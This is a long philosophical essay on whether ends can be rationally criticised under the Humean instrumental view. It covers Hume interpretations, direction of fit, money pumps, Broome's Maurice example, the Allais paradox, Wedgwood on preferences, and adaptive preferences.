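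The argument is valid, but Millgram thinks its premises beg the question. Someone who believes in practical reasoning (reasoning about what to do or want) will not grant that reason deals only with truth and falsehood. She may also doubt that passions represent nothing, since emotions seem both to respond to the world and to motivate action. Fear of a dog, for example, represents the dog as dangerous and makes a person back away.

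According to Millgram, Hume found these premises so easy to accept because he thought of ideas as something like mental pictures, which represent things by resembling them. On this view, two pictures of the same thing can differ only in their brightness, or "vivacity". A bright picture of a golden mountain is a belief that there is one, and a dimmer picture is just imagining one. This one scale already has to separate sensations, memories, beliefs and imaginings, and it has no obvious place for desires. Few philosophers now accept the picture theory, so a modern Humean needs some other reason to think that desires have nothing to get right.

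### Was Hume a Humean?

The economist Robert Sugden has read Hume in two ways. Sugden (1991), in *Rational Choice*, credits Hume with the most famous statement of the instrumental view, on which an act is irrational if it is not the best means to the agent's ends. Sugden (2006), in *Hume's Non-Instrumental and Non-Propositional Decision Theory*, argues that Hume did not think actions could be rational or irrational at all. On this reading, Hume regarded desires as primitive motivations to which standards of consistency do not apply. Sugden thinks Hume's theory explains action well enough without a standard of rational choice, and that it fits current work in experimental psychology.

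Millgram had reached a similar conclusion from the structure of Hume's arguments. If they are valid, they show that there is no practical reasoning at all, rather than that all practical reasoning is about means. Suppose that a woman wants a persimmon, knows there is one on top of the refrigerator, and has no competing desire, yet feels no inclination to fetch it. According to Millgram's Hume, she is making no mistake, because reason can do no more than establish where the fruit is.

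Jean Hampton and Christine Korsgaard also read Hume as a sceptic about practical reason. Hampton pointed to his remark about preferring a lesser good. If a person's greater good is whatever serves the end she prefers, Hume is saying that knowingly choosing against it is not contrary to reason.

On this reading, Hume is a poor ally for the economists and decision theorists who cite him, because they want to condemn bad choices of means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) retells John Broome's example of a man who knows that his hotel is on fire and that he can escape only through the open window. He intends to live, but he sits on the windowsill, singing happily, until the fire kills him. He has no false beliefs, so Hume would have to say either that this could not happen or that the man is not irrational. The entry also gives an example of the opposite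 kind, a driver who is not irrational even though he stays on a certain highway because he falsely believes it is the only way to reach Memphis, where he wants to go.

Kieran Setiya argued against the sceptical reading in *Hume on Practical Reason* (2004), and Persu, in *Instrumentelle Rationalität und Skeptizismus*, weighs Setiya's interpretation against Hampton's. Kong (2013), in *Hume and practical reason*, objects that the sceptics read Kantian assumptions into Hume, and that a sceptical Hume could not justify what he says about politics. Opponents of the sceptical reading can also point out that Hume uses "reason" to mean the faculty that discovers truth and falsehood, so denying that reason can condemn an action leaves room for some other standard of sensible conduct. Even so, the sceptics seem to be right that the two arguments in the *Treatise* give no special status to reasoning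 about means.

The Humean view can be defended even if Hume didn't hold it. Hubin (1999), in *What's Special About Humeanism*, does so while accepting that Hume seems to have had no theory of practical rationality. But *Hume and instrumental reason* (1998) raises a difficulty for people who use Hume's argument today. It argues that his case against every kind of practical reason can be rebuilt from assumptions central to the modern instrumental view. If so, the argument that protects the poisoner's ends from rational criticism also protects the man on the windowsill, and a modern Humean needs a different argument that protects only ends.

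### Is there anything for ends to get right?

Many Humeans have replaced Hume's pictures with a distinction drawn by Elizabeth Anscombe. She imagined a man shopping from a list while a detective follows him and records what he buys. If the detective's list does not match the basket, the list is wrong, but if the shopper's list does not match, he has bought the wrong things. Beliefs are like the detective's list because a person ought to change them to fit the world, whereas desires are like the shopper's because a person satisfies them by changing the world. Michael Smith used this difference in "direction of fit" to defend Hume's theory of motivation. Sugden's survey explains that it seems to support the theory because a person who acts has a goal, and having a goal is a state that the world has to fit, so beliefs alone could never provide one.

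A first argument for leaving ends outside rational criticism is that no test could settle whether the patient should live, although tests can bring people to agree about the drugs.

*Practical Rationality and the Limits of Instrumentalism* (1996), a University of Arizona dissertation, argues that the standard examples of irrational desires merely appeal to intuitions, which many people will not share in every case. It adds that some disputes about ends are really about means, or about what an end consists in. For instance, someone who tells a friend that fame isn't worth having may mean that the friend wants respect and that fame won't bring it.

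But disagreement shows only that a question is hard to settle. The argument from direction of fit is also weaker than it seems. A shopping list can't be false, but it can be bad, for example if the shopper has a baby at home and left milk off the list. The Humean has a good reply: the list is bad only in relation to a further purpose, feeding the baby, and an ultimate end has no further purpose. The critic of ends therefore needs a standard that is not just another purpose. Derek Parfit tried to show that there is one by inventing people whose ultimate preferences strike almost everyone as irrational.

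A more damaging problem is that the argument applies equally to the Humean's own rule. If no test could show that the poisoner's end is wrong, it is unclear what test could show that people ought to take the means to their ends. The encyclopedia entry credits Hampton and Russ Shafer-Landau with the point that an "ought" that depends on what someone wants needs explaining as much as one that doesn't. A Humean who relies on there being no facts about ends should, it seems, also doubt that the man on the windowsill is irrational. Some Humeans would accept that, but most want to criticise him.

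### Reasons that can move people

The second argument starts from the idea that a reason to act must be something that could move the person who has it. Bernard Williams accepted the hard consequence that a man who treats his wife badly has no reason to stop if he would still have no motive to stop after deliberating soundly. On this view, other people can still truly call him brutal or selfish.

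Hubin explains that the connection between reasons and motives can't be too tight, because people sometimes feel no inclination to do what they themselves judge best. A Humean can claim at most that a person will be moved by her reasons insofar as she is rational, and Korsgaard objected in 1986 that every theory can claim that. For example, a theory might hold that people have reason to do whatever everyone would approve of from some impartial standpoint. Its defenders can add that being rational includes being moved by such approval.

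Hubin responds by separating two claims within Humeanism. The first, which he calls pure instrumentalism, is that anyone who has a reason for an end has a reason for the means to it. The second is that a person's reasons ultimately come from what she wants, values or cares about. Pure instrumentalism does not determine which ends people have reason to pursue, and Hubin thinks even Kant accepted it. By itself it gives nobody a reason to do anything, because it applies only when someone already has a reason for an end.

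Hubin defends pure instrumentalism against two apparent counterexamples. In one, the Devil offers a thirsty hiker a glass of cold ale in exchange for his child's soul. It sounds wrong to say that the hiker has any reason to accept. Hubin replies that the hiker may have a reason, but that it is so heavily outweighed that mentioning it would be misleading.

In the other, a man longs for the respect of his estranged brother, and a psychosurgeon offers to produce it by operating on the brother's brain. The man may feel that he has no reason at all to agree. If so, Hubin says, he wanted his brother to respect him for something he had done, not just to respect him for any cause, and the operation would not achieve that. Decision theorists are similarly specific when they include everything the agent cares about in their descriptions of outcomes.

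Hubin argues that if everyone accepts pure instrumentalism, then Humean reasons do have a special hold on people. He calls the charge of Humean irrationality "unshruggable". Suppose someone tells the poisoner that killing the patient will reduce the general happiness. He can answer that he doesn't care about the general happiness. He has no such answer if he is told that drug A won't achieve what he wants. He might still pick drug A, but then he would be failing to take the means to his own end, which is irrational on any theory. Or he might value the death and yet feel no inclination to bring it about. Hubin thinks this is possible but very odd, because valuing something partly consists in tending to pursue it.

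Hubin suspects that some critics of Humeanism want "a bigger club" to use on immoral people, who have already ignored the charge of immorality. The charge of irrationality seems more forceful because it appeals to what the accused cares about. If being rational meant giving everyone's interests equal weight, an immoral person could ask "Who cares about rationality?" as easily as he now asks "Who cares about morality?"

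This is the best of the four arguments. It rests on a real difference between telling the poisoner that he has chosen the wrong drug and telling him that he is wicked. But it does not show that a criticism of someone's rationality must be one he can't shrug off. A man who believes things without evidence, and doesn't care, can shrug off the criticism, but he is still irrational. A Humean could reply that belief is a special case, because believing something involves taking it to be true, so no believer can be wholly indifferent to the truth. That may be right, but the Humean would then have to show that action has no comparable aim.

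Hubin leaves aside the objections that Humeanism has counterintuitive consequences and that it is not really a theory of what people ought to do, and he only conjectures that no rival theory can match its link to motivation. He also describes a kind of thinking that Humeanism fits badly. Someone who wonders whether to care about morality may be trying out an outlook to see whether to adopt it, rather than looking for means to an end or trying to discover what she already values. Hubin says this is sometimes "an act of self-creation". She then has no settled utility function to consult, because she is still deciding what to value.

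### Neutrality between ways of life

A third argument for the Humean view is that people as different as a monk, a gambler and a parent of six can all use expected utility theory without being told to live differently. If a theory of rationality ranked people's ends, whoever wrote the ranking might mistake an unfamiliar way of life for a failure of reason. According to Trincado, Jeremy Bentham held that individuals are always right about what is best for them. Isaiah Berlin thought that there are many values, which often conflict, and that no single rational system puts them in order. He warned that attempts to impose such a system could end in authoritarian rule.

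These are good reasons not to coerce people, but they do not show that every end is rationally acceptable. Someone can think a neighbour's ambition is irrational and still think it would be wrong to interfere. Berlin's pluralism fits better with a middle position. If there are many real values, people can reasonably live in many different ways, but it doesn't follow that every way of living is reasonable. The man who would destroy the world to save his finger is not choosing one of Berlin's values over another, because the destruction would end all of them.

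The theory is also less neutral than it looks. Sugden's survey describes a woman, Jane, who can have £10 for certain or £15,000 if a fair coin lands heads ten times in a row, a chance of 1 in 1,024. She strongly desires the £15,000 and weakly desires the £10, but has no idea how to weigh the strong desire's poor prospects against the weak desire's certainty. If the sure sum goes up to £10.01, she is just as stuck, even though she has no trouble choosing £10.01 over £10.

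Jane's preferences violate the axioms. She has no preference between the gamble and either sure sum, so Completeness implies that she is indifferent in both cases. Transitivity then implies that she is indifferent between £10 and £10.01, but she prefers £10.01. Sugden argues that a Humean has no grounds for calling her irrational. She has no false beliefs. Her desires lack the structure that the theory requires, but if desires are psychological facts that aren't open to rational criticism, neither is their structure.

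Someone torn between two of Berlin's conflicting values could easily be in Jane's position. So the theory is neutral among people who can rank everything, whatever their rankings, but not between them and people who can't.

### Explanation with fixed tastes

Economists also take ends as given because doing so helps them explain behaviour. *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* ("there is no disputing about tastes"), a 1977 paper by George Stigler and Gary Becker, proposes treating tastes as stable over time and similar among people. It compares them to the Rocky Mountains, which will still be there next year and are the same for everyone. A change in tastes could account for any sales figures, so citing one explains nothing. If umbrella sales double, an economist who holds tastes fixed has to look for a change in prices, incomes or circumstances, such as a wet summer.

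Stigler and Becker applied the method even to cases in which tastes seem to change. For example, the more someone listens to good music, the more she tends to enjoy it. They attributed this to a growing skill rather than a new taste. On their account, listening builds a skill that lets her get the same appreciation in less time, so she seeks more of it.

This is sound advice for a researcher tempted by easy explanations. But the method has its own risk, because nobody observes the listener's skill directly, so an economist could invoke unseen skills as freely as others invoke unseen tastes. Even where the method works, it doesn't support the Humean view. An economist can hold tastes fixed without thinking they are all rational, just as an epidemiologist can hold smoking rates fixed in a model without thinking smoking is beyond criticism.

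The method also fits poorly with the Humean's favourite examples. Stigler and Becker would have us assume that the doctor and the poisoner have similar basic tastes, and look for circumstances that make the death more profitable for the poisoner. That would often be a good guess, because many poisoners kill for material gain. But the Humean view is about people who differ in what they want for its own sake, and Stigler and Becker's assumption largely rules out such differences.

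Some economists say that their theory only predicts behaviour, and that "rational" just means consistent. Sugden replies that choices are consistent only relative to some theory, so in this sense any theory that correctly predicts people's choices makes those people rational. "Rational" then implies nothing about how anyone ought to choose.

### The utility function "not up for grabs"

A popular modern slogan for the Humean view is that the utility function is "not up for grabs". LessWrong's *The Utility Function Is Not Up For Grabs* explains that the rules of decision theory help a person to win but don't specify what counts as winning. The slogan is useful against a common kind of bad advice, in which an adviser replaces a person's ends with her own. For example, she might tell a man that it is irrational to keep a promise to a dead friend, at some expense, because the friend will never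 know.

The page allows two exceptions. A person may be wrong about what she wants, and what she thinks she wants may be inconsistent. Hume could have accepted the first, because a belief about one's own desires can be false like any other belief. A medical student might sincerely think she wants to be a surgeon, then discover that she only wanted her father's approval. The second exception goes beyond Hume, for the reason Jane's case illustrates. It belongs to the moderate Humean view. Broome has argued that this view is unstable, because nobody can tell whether preferences are inconsistent without judging which differences between outcomes are worth caring about. Neither exception applies to a poisoner who knows what he wants and has consistent preferences.

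The philosopher Nick Bostrom extended the idea to artificial minds in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). His orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, so a machine far cleverer than any human might care only about making paperclips. We would expect this if reasoning can't correct ultimate ends, because more reasoning wouldn't correct them either. The main objection is that a sufficiently intelligent being would discover what is truly worth pursuing and would then pursue it. This assumes that there are facts about what is worth pursuing, and that knowing them is enough to motivate any intelligent being. Bostrom can avoid arguing about either assumption, because by "intelligence" he means skill at prediction, planning and reasoning about means. A machine might have that skill and still lack something that full rationality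 requires, so his thesis could be true even if the Humean view is false, and it therefore can't be used as evidence for that view. The thesis also concerns only what is possible in principle, not which goals a machine built in a particular way would be likely to have.

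## Can preferences be tested for consistency without judging what they are for?

A poisoner satisfies every requirement of expected utility theory if his preferences are consistent, but not if they are circular. Moderate Humeans think circular preferences are irrational. Broome's *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993) contrasts this view with that of extreme Humeans, who think that not even a combination of preferences can be irrational.

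According to Broome, we can't test people's preferences for consistency without taking a view about what is worth wanting, although it looks as if we could. To find an inconsistency, we have to know when two preferences concern the same outcome, and he argues that knowing this requires such a view.

### The money pump

The money pump is the best-known argument that consistency should matter even to someone who doesn't already care about it. Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes published it in 1955. Suppose a collector prefers a clock to a vase, the vase to a mirror, and the mirror to the clock. She owns the clock, and she will pay £1 to swap anything she has for something she likes better. If a dealer offers her the mirror, then the vase, then the clock, she will accept each swap and end up with the clock she started with and £3 less.

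| The dealer's offer | What she has after accepting | Total paid |
|---|---|---|
| the mirror for her clock and £1 | the mirror | £1 |
| the vase for her mirror and £1 | the vase | £2 |
| the clock for her vase and £1 | the clock | £3 |

After one round she has her own clock back and is £3 poorer, and the dealer can start again. He didn't need to know anything about the goods that she didn't know. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, she needs a definite preference at only one of the swaps, where she pays. She can be indifferent at two others and make them for nothing.

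The argument suits a Humean because it doesn't depend on whether clocks are worth having. The collector ends up worse off by her own standards, so she can't easily dismiss the criticism.

It does assume, though, that some fee is small enough for her to pay at each swap. Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, notes that this implies Continuity, which not everyone accepts. It also assumes that she always trades up when she can. If she would be content with any of the three objects and keeps the first one she gets, the dealer earns nothing from her.

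A collector who sees all three offers coming can also protect herself without changing her preferences. She knows that if she takes the vase, she will then pay to swap it for the clock, and end up with the clock again and £3 less. She would rather keep the mirror, so she accepts the first offer and refuses the second. She finishes with the mirror for £1, which she prefers to the clock she started with. Johan Gustafsson and others have revised the argument, partly to deal with people who plan ahead in this way.

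Hal Arkes, Gerd Gigerenzer and Ralph Hertwig examined more than 100 studies of people who violated the axioms and found no evidence that any of them had lost money this way. This finding has limited force against the argument, because the pump is supposed to show that the collector's preferences work against each other, and they could do so even if she never met a dealer.

Katja Grace asks whether someone with incoherent preferences has any reason, from her own point of view, to become more coherent. The collector dislikes being £3 poorer, but she got there through three trades, each of which she considered an improvement. If she reforms because of the loss, she is trusting her preference for money and ignoring the three preferences that led her to spend it. Grace also points out that a small incoherence can spread. Suppose someone is indifferent between an apple and $1, and also between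 an apple and $2. She could swap $2 for an apple and the apple for $1 without minding either trade, so it isn't clear that losing a dollar is bad by her standards. She could conclude that it would be better to be more coherent, or equally that it would be better to be less so.

Grace accepts that slightly incoherent people don't seem indifferent to everything, and that people seem to become more coherent over time. The collector would surely refuse if the dealer simply asked her for £3, so she can recognise the conflict in her preferences for herself. But she can't tell from the pump which preference to give up.

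Broome defends Transitivity in a different way, which doesn't involve dealers. He thinks it is part of the meaning of "better than" that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. If preferences are judgements about what is better, they ought to be transitive too. A Humean can't easily use this defence, because she doesn't think preferences have to match any facts about what is better.

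### Maurice and the trip to Rome

The collector gets the same clock whatever she gives up for it. Some outcomes are harder to specify, as Broome shows with the example of a traveller called Maurice.

If Maurice can either visit Rome or stay at home, he prefers to stay at home, because visiting cities bores him. If he can either visit Rome or go mountaineering, he prefers Rome, because mountaineering frightens him. But if he can either go mountaineering or stay at home, he prefers mountaineering, because he thinks it would be cowardly to stay at home. He doesn't think it cowardly to choose Rome over the mountains, since visiting Rome is a cultured thing to do.

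His preferences are circular, but he doesn't seem confused. The natural defence is that "staying at home" covers two outcomes, one of which involves cowardice.

| The choice | With three outcomes, he prefers | With four outcomes, he prefers |
|---|---|---|
| Home or Rome | home to Rome | home, having turned down Rome, to Rome |
| Rome or mountaineering | Rome to mountaineering | Rome to mountaineering |
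| Mountaineering or home | mountaineering to home | mountaineering to home, having turned down mountaineering |
| All three together | a circle | a ranking from best to worst, with one way of staying at home at each end |

Decision theorists call this redescribing or reindividuating the outcomes. It is often sensible. *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?* (Baccelli and Mongin, 2021) discusses two cases that Amartya Sen published in 1993. In one, a guest takes the middle-sized slice when there are three slices of cake, but takes the smaller slice when the largest is gone. She thinks it rude to take the biggest slice, which explains why she seems to change her mind about the two that remain. In the other, someone accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea, but would stay away if the acquaintance offered a choice of tea or cocaine, because she would learn something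 about her host from the second offer.

Sen concluded that purely formal conditions on choice can't be all there is to rationality, because we can't tell whether a pattern of choices makes sense until we know what the person is trying to do. A moderate Humean could agree. She needs to know what Maurice cares about before she can test him for consistency, but she can find that out without judging whether he is right to care about it. Broome argues that knowing what Maurice cares about isn't enough.

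### Broome's argument

1. Maurice seems rational, so if rational preferences must be transitive, his two ways of staying at home have to count as different outcomes.
2. If every difference between outcomes could justify a split like this, we could remove any circle. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A could always distinguish "A when the alternative is B" from "A when the alternative is C".
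3. Transitivity would then rule out no pattern of choices at all.
4. To prevent this, we need a rule about which differences count. We could treat outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Or we could split outcomes as finely as we like, but require people to be indifferent between them when there is no difference of that kind.
5. Under either rule, some preferences are irrational because of what they are about, however well they fit with the person's other preferences.
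6. A moderate Humean can't accept that. So she must either become an extreme Humean or stop being a Humean.

Filipović's investor, Herb, shows what happens without a rule. Herb is choosing between shares in Fiat, Renault and Volkswagen. He hates the idea of buying Fiat instead of Volkswagen, or Volkswagen instead of Renault, but he likes the idea of buying Fiat instead of Renault. So he prefers Fiat to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat. We can turn this into a ranking, as we did for Maurice, by splitting "Fiat" according to the company he turned down, yet Herb's preferences still look circular.

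In Filipović's story, Herb's only objective is a higher return. The moderate Humean can easily criticise him, because the return on Fiat shares doesn't depend on which other shares he turned down, so his choices serve his own end badly. A Herb who cares about the pairings for their own sake is a harder case. His preferences have the same structure as Maurice's, and if we still want to call him irrational, it seems we have to say that cowardice is worth caring about and the name of a rejected car company isn't.

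Broome is willing to say this. In his view, a difference between outcomes can justify a preference only if it affects how good they are, so if staying at home really is cowardly, Maurice is not being irrational. But it is hard to say which differences qualify. Filipović imagines that Maurice would watch a documentary about mountains at home, and would feel silly doing so after refusing to climb one. To decide whether feeling silly makes staying at home a worse outcome, as cowardice does, we need to know whether it is reasonable for him to care about feeling silly, which is what the rule was supposed to tell us. Maurice might also wonder why he should follow a rule that makes him ignore something he minds about.

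Even if Broome is right, his rule for splitting outcomes allows less rational criticism of ends than it may seem to. It specifies which differences can justify a preference, but doesn't by itself settle which way the preference should go. The difference between a patient's living and dying obviously matters, so the rule lets the poisoner treat them as different outcomes. We would need a further principle to show that he is irrational to prefer the death.

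### Can the money pump decide which differences count?

The moderate Humean can't use the money pump to decide how to describe outcomes, because Maurice can lose money even if we distinguish four outcomes and he ranks them consistently. He pays to swap a mountaineering trip for a trip to Rome, then pays again to stay at home. The dealer now offers him the mountaineering trip. Staying at home has become cowardly, so he pays a third time and ends up with the trip he started with.

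Broome replies that this is sharp practice, as if the dealer had stolen Maurice's shirt and sold it back to him. Before the last offer, Maurice could stay at home without being a coward, and the offer took that option away. This seems a fair defence of Maurice. Filipović objects that the dealer has no special knowledge and has played no trick, and that if obeying the axioms is supposed to protect people from exploitation, it should protect them from this.

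Whoever is right about the dealer, the moderate Humean has a problem. The dealer trades in trips and treats every week at home as the same outcome. If the Humean describes the outcomes as the dealer does, the money pump works, but it counts against Maurice, who seemed sensible. If she describes them as Maurice does, his preferences are transitive, but he still loses money.

### The same device with money at stake

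Redescription can rescue other axioms too. In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais published a case against expected utility theory, and against the Independence axiom in particular. The prizes are in millions of francs.

| Lottery | Chance of 500 | Chance of 100 | Chance of nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| B | 10% | 89% | 1% |
| C | 0 | 11% | 89% |
| D | 10% | 0 | 90% |

Allais thought it reasonable to choose A over B, because A makes a large sum certain, and D over C, because the chances of winning are nearly the same and D's prize is much bigger. No utility function for money allows both. Anyone who maximises expected utility prefers A to B if and only if

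0.11 × u(100) > 0.10 × u(500) + 0.01 × u(0),

and we get the same condition for preferring C to D after cancelling what the two lotteries share. So whoever chooses A should also choose C.

A defender of the theory can say that Allais's description of the outcomes leaves out regret. Someone who picks B and wins nothing regrets turning down a certain 100 million, which is worse than winning nothing without that regret. Let the utility of 100 million be 1, of 500 million 1.2, of nothing 0, and of nothing with that regret −2. Then A has an expected utility of 1 and B 0.99, while C has 0.11 and D 0.12. Allais's choices, A and D, now maximise expected utility.

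Independence didn't constrain the choice of −2, since any number below −1 would have worked with these other values. Baccelli and Mongin complain that redescriptions are often trivial in this way, because they protect an axiom only by making it no longer apply. They think a redescription should have to fit into a developed theory. When they try this for Allais's case with the existing theories of regret and disappointment, they find that a theory can keep the axiom or account for Allais's choices, but not both. They advise defending either the axiom or the people who violate it, instead of redescribing the problem away.

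### How a moderate Humean might reply

James Dreier argued in 1996 that Transitivity still constrains preferences even when people can split outcomes as they like. If Maurice prefers "home, having turned down Rome" to Rome, and Rome to mountaineering, then he must also prefer "home, having turned down Rome" to mountaineering. He can never face that choice, because if he could go mountaineering, he would be turning that down by staying home. But he can imagine it by asking himself whether he would rather be at home or on a mountain if staying home weren't cowardly. If he would still rather be on the mountain, his preferences are circular even with "home" split.

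This reply keeps some of the test's force, and it stays Humean because we ask only whether cowardice matters to Maurice. The test would catch someone who had never noticed that his preferences were circular, but not a Herb who really minds about the pairings, since he could easily have all the right hypothetical preferences. Filipović thinks this makes the theory too weak. It is less clear that a Humean should be worried, since Herb's feelings about Fiat are no stranger than preferring the destruction of the world to a scratched finger, which she already accepts a man could rationally do.

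*Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory* (Mamou 2020) raises a different problem for Dreier. A traveller could have the same three preferences as Maurice but different reasons. She loves skiing and prefers it to staying at home, and she loves Rome even more, but she gets homesick in Rome if she knows she could have stayed at home. The option she needs to split is Rome. If we ask her Dreier's question about staying at home, she will say she would rather ski, and she will fail a test she ought to pass. Dreier could ask about every possible split instead, but then people would have to work through a long list of impossible choices before they could count as rational.

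Mamou's own reply is that Broome has misunderstood what decision theory is for. Decision theorists assume that a description of the outcomes includes everything that matters to the person choosing, so Maurice's two descriptions, one with three outcomes and one with four, can't both be complete. If the one with three is complete, his preferences are intransitive and he is irrational, but neither is true if the complete description is the one with four. Deciding between the descriptions requires a separate theory of representation, which nobody has yet worked out.

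A famous experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman depends on the same assumption. A disease is expected to kill 600 people. Most subjects would rather save 200 of them for certain than take a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. But most would also rather take a one-in-three chance that nobody dies than let 400 die for certain. Both choices are between the same two options, described in different words. We can call the subjects inconsistent only if we assume that they care about how many people live and die, and see no difference between being saved and not dying.

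Mamou seems right about how decision theorists work, but it is less obvious that this helps the Humean. As Filipović points out, Herb would insist that the pairings matter to him, so a complete description of what he cares about would include them, and he would pass the consistency test. A theory of representation that left them out would need a reason for doing so. Mamou accepts that an argument against Humeanism could still succeed at that earlier stage. His reply therefore protects the formal theory from Broome's argument, but the Humean still has to say who may describe the outcomes, and how.

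Psychology might offer a better answer. One proposal in the encyclopedia entry is to describe a person's preferences in whatever way best balances accuracy and simplicity across all her attitudes. Suppose that Maurice also hides his nerves at the dentist and despises friends who back out of dares. A dislike of cowardice then explains a lot about him, so we have good reason to include it when we describe his outcomes. If Herb's feelings about pairs of car companies explain only the three choices that seemed inconsistent, we have much less reason to include them.

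This reply keeps more of the test's force than the others do, while still letting people care about whatever they like. A split needs evidence about what the person is like. But the interpreter has to be careful about her own standards. Wedgwood, in *Must rational intentions maximize utility?*, describes a way of interpreting behaviour that requires us to attribute, as far as possible, preferences that obey the axioms and are broadly normal for someone in the person's position. An interpreter who tries hard to find preferences that obey the axioms will rarely discover that anyone has broken them. And if she favours normal preferences, she is using a standard for what people want, even if only a statistical one.

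Other philosophers are willing to give up the test. Francesco Guala treats expected utility theory as a way of organising what we know about someone's beliefs and desires. On this view it doesn't matter that we can fit the theory to anybody, because we aren't trying to find out who is irrational. Mongin (2018) attributes to David Lewis the related thesis that decision theory is just everyday talk about belief and desire put into formal language, and rejects it as too simple. Guala's approach may well be useful in describing minds. But someone who takes it can't say that the poisoner is rational because his preferences fit the theory, since on this approach everyone's do.

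Filipović prefers to give up transitivity as a universal rule. He would describe outcomes as the dealer does, as things a person could choose or exchange whatever else was on offer. ($100 that a person stole still differs from $100 that someone gave her, because that difference doesn't depend on the alternatives.) Maurice then has circular preferences, which Filipović thinks can be rational. Maurice can still decide, for example by taking the first acceptable trip. On this view, transitivity is a good rule for some kinds of decision and a bad one for others. That is reasonable in Maurice's case, but we then need a way to tell which kind of decision we are looking at, and we can't do that by checking consistency alone.

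### What kind of preference could obey the axioms?

Broome's argument concerns the outcomes that people have preferences about, whereas Wedgwood asks what a preference is. He accepts that rational choices maximise the expectation of some sort of value, but denies that this value could be utility, understood as a measure of the agent's preferences. He considers three things that "preferring" might mean.

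If preferring one thing to another means liking it more, preferences don't form a single ranking, because likings are partial and they conflict. Someone can, without being irrational, enjoy a man's company because he is witty and dislike it because he is callous.

Preferring one thing to another might mean being disposed to choose it, or having made a conditional choice between the two. Wedgwood dismisses mere dispositions because rationality constrains them less tightly than actual attitudes, and he concentrates on conditional choices. Suppose someone is deciding between a career in the army and a career in the church. She doesn't think that either is better or that they are exactly equal, and she regards both as eligible. She is then offered a third option, the same army career with $500 more in salary. She rules out the worse-paid army career but still considers the church eligible. According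 to Wedgwood, she now prefers the church to the worse-paid army career, although she had no such preference when those were her only options. No single set of utilities can represent both attitudes.

We could distinguish options by what else is available, as we did with Maurice. But Wedgwood argues that this would undermine the representation theorem, whose proof requires the same outcome to appear as a prize in many different lotteries. If every outcome includes a fixed list of rejected alternatives, we can't put it into a lottery where those alternatives are absent.

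The remaining possibility is that to prefer A to B is to judge that A is better. This judgement has to compare how good an agent expects each option to be, not just which is more likely to be better. Suppose she is 51 per cent confident that A is better by 1 unit and 49 per cent confident that B is better by 100. She ought to choose B, since A's expected advantage is 0.51 × 1 − 0.49 × 100, or about −48. Expectations like these will obey the consistency axioms as long as her degrees of belief obey the rules of probability. But then she is maximising expected goodness, and talk of preference and utility adds nothing. Wedgwood concludes that the only preferences sure to satisfy the axioms are ones that a Humean can't use.

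A Humean has two good replies. The first is that people can want something, all things considered, without judging it to be good. The poisoner might agree that the patient's death would be bad and still want it more than anything else. Wedgwood would say that such an overall desire must really be a choice or a value judgement, since it results from reasoning and mere likings don't. That doesn't seem to follow, because someone could weigh up everything she cares about without forming any view about what is good.

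The other reply, about the two careers, is that the woman turned down the worse-paid army career because a better-paid one was available, which doesn't show that she preferred the church to the worse-paid army career. The apparent contradiction disappears if we look only at choices between two options at a time. She prefers the better-paid army career to the worse-paid one, and has no preference between the church and either army career. That violates Completeness, but many Humeans never thought that rationality required a complete ranking.

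Choices between two options at a time are a problem for the Humean, because Maurice's preferences in those choices are circular. To remove the circularity, she has to distinguish his outcomes by what he turned down, and then she needs an answer to Wedgwood's point about lotteries. Dreier's answer is the obvious one to try. If Maurice can imagine comparing a guilt-free week at home with a week in the mountains, perhaps he can also imagine winning that week at home in a lottery, even though nobody could ever offer him such a lottery.

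## How do values become distorted, and what does their rational pursuit then cause?

Tests of consistency apply to a person's preferences regardless of how she acquired them. In *Rationality and Freedom* (2002), Amartya Sen imagined an adviser who sees a man cutting off his toes with a blunt knife. Because the adviser takes ends as given, he recommends a sharper knife. Most people would first ask why the man wants to lose his toes, and some answers would lead them to call his values distorted. They could mean at least four things by "distorted", and expected utility theory can help with only one.

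### Four kinds of distortion

The man's want may rest on a false belief that his healthy toes are gangrenous, in which case he would give it up if he learned the truth. Deprivation shapes other wants, as when a girl whose family won't send her to school stops wanting to learn. Others come from compulsion, such as a smoker's craving for cigarettes, or from manipulation, as when a lonely recruit comes to live for the approval of a sect leader who has spent months cultivating him. Many people would also call the poisoner's wish for his patient's death distorted because it aims at harm, however he came to have it.

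| Source of the distortion | Can we detect it with the standard theory? | Who is usually harmed |
|---|---|---|
| False belief | Yes, if the evidence is against the belief | The person, and anyone her mistake affects |
| Deprivation | No | The person, often to the benefit of those who have more |
| Compulsion or manipulation | No | The person, often to the benefit of a seller or manipulator |
| An aim of harming | No | Other people |

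By the theory's own rules, the man should change his mind once a doctor shows him that the toes are healthy. The girl, the smoker, the recruit and the poisoner may have no false beliefs. The problem seems to lie in their utility functions, which the theory takes as given.

In practice the kinds overlap. Manipulators often lie, and learning the truth can then undo their influence. If a sect leader promises his recruits that the world will end in June, they can see in July that he was wrong. His influence is much harder to undo if he has changed what they care about.

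The social theorist Jon Elster tried to extend the theory of rationality to such cases. In *Rational Choice Theory Considered as Psychology and Moral Philosophy*, Mongin (1991) explains that Elster distinguished a thin theory, which takes preferences and available options as given, from a broad theory, which also examines whether beliefs and preferences are themselves rational. Under the broad theory, people ought to base their beliefs on the available evidence. Elster proposed autonomy as the standard for desires, but he could not find a definition that satisfied him. He settled for treating it as "a mere residual", meaning whatever remains once we set aside desires produced by irrational mechanisms. In *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, Colburn (2011) objects that this is circular, because we need to know what autonomy is before we can tell which mechanisms undermine it.

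### The fox and the grapes

Elster's main example of such a mechanism is the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and declares them sour. The fox may have talked himself into a false belief about how the grapes taste, in which case tasting one would correct him. Or his tastes may have changed, so that he no longer wants grapes of that kind however they taste, in which case he has made no mistake about the grapes. Elster calls a preference adaptive when it has shrunk or shifted in this way to fit what a person can get.

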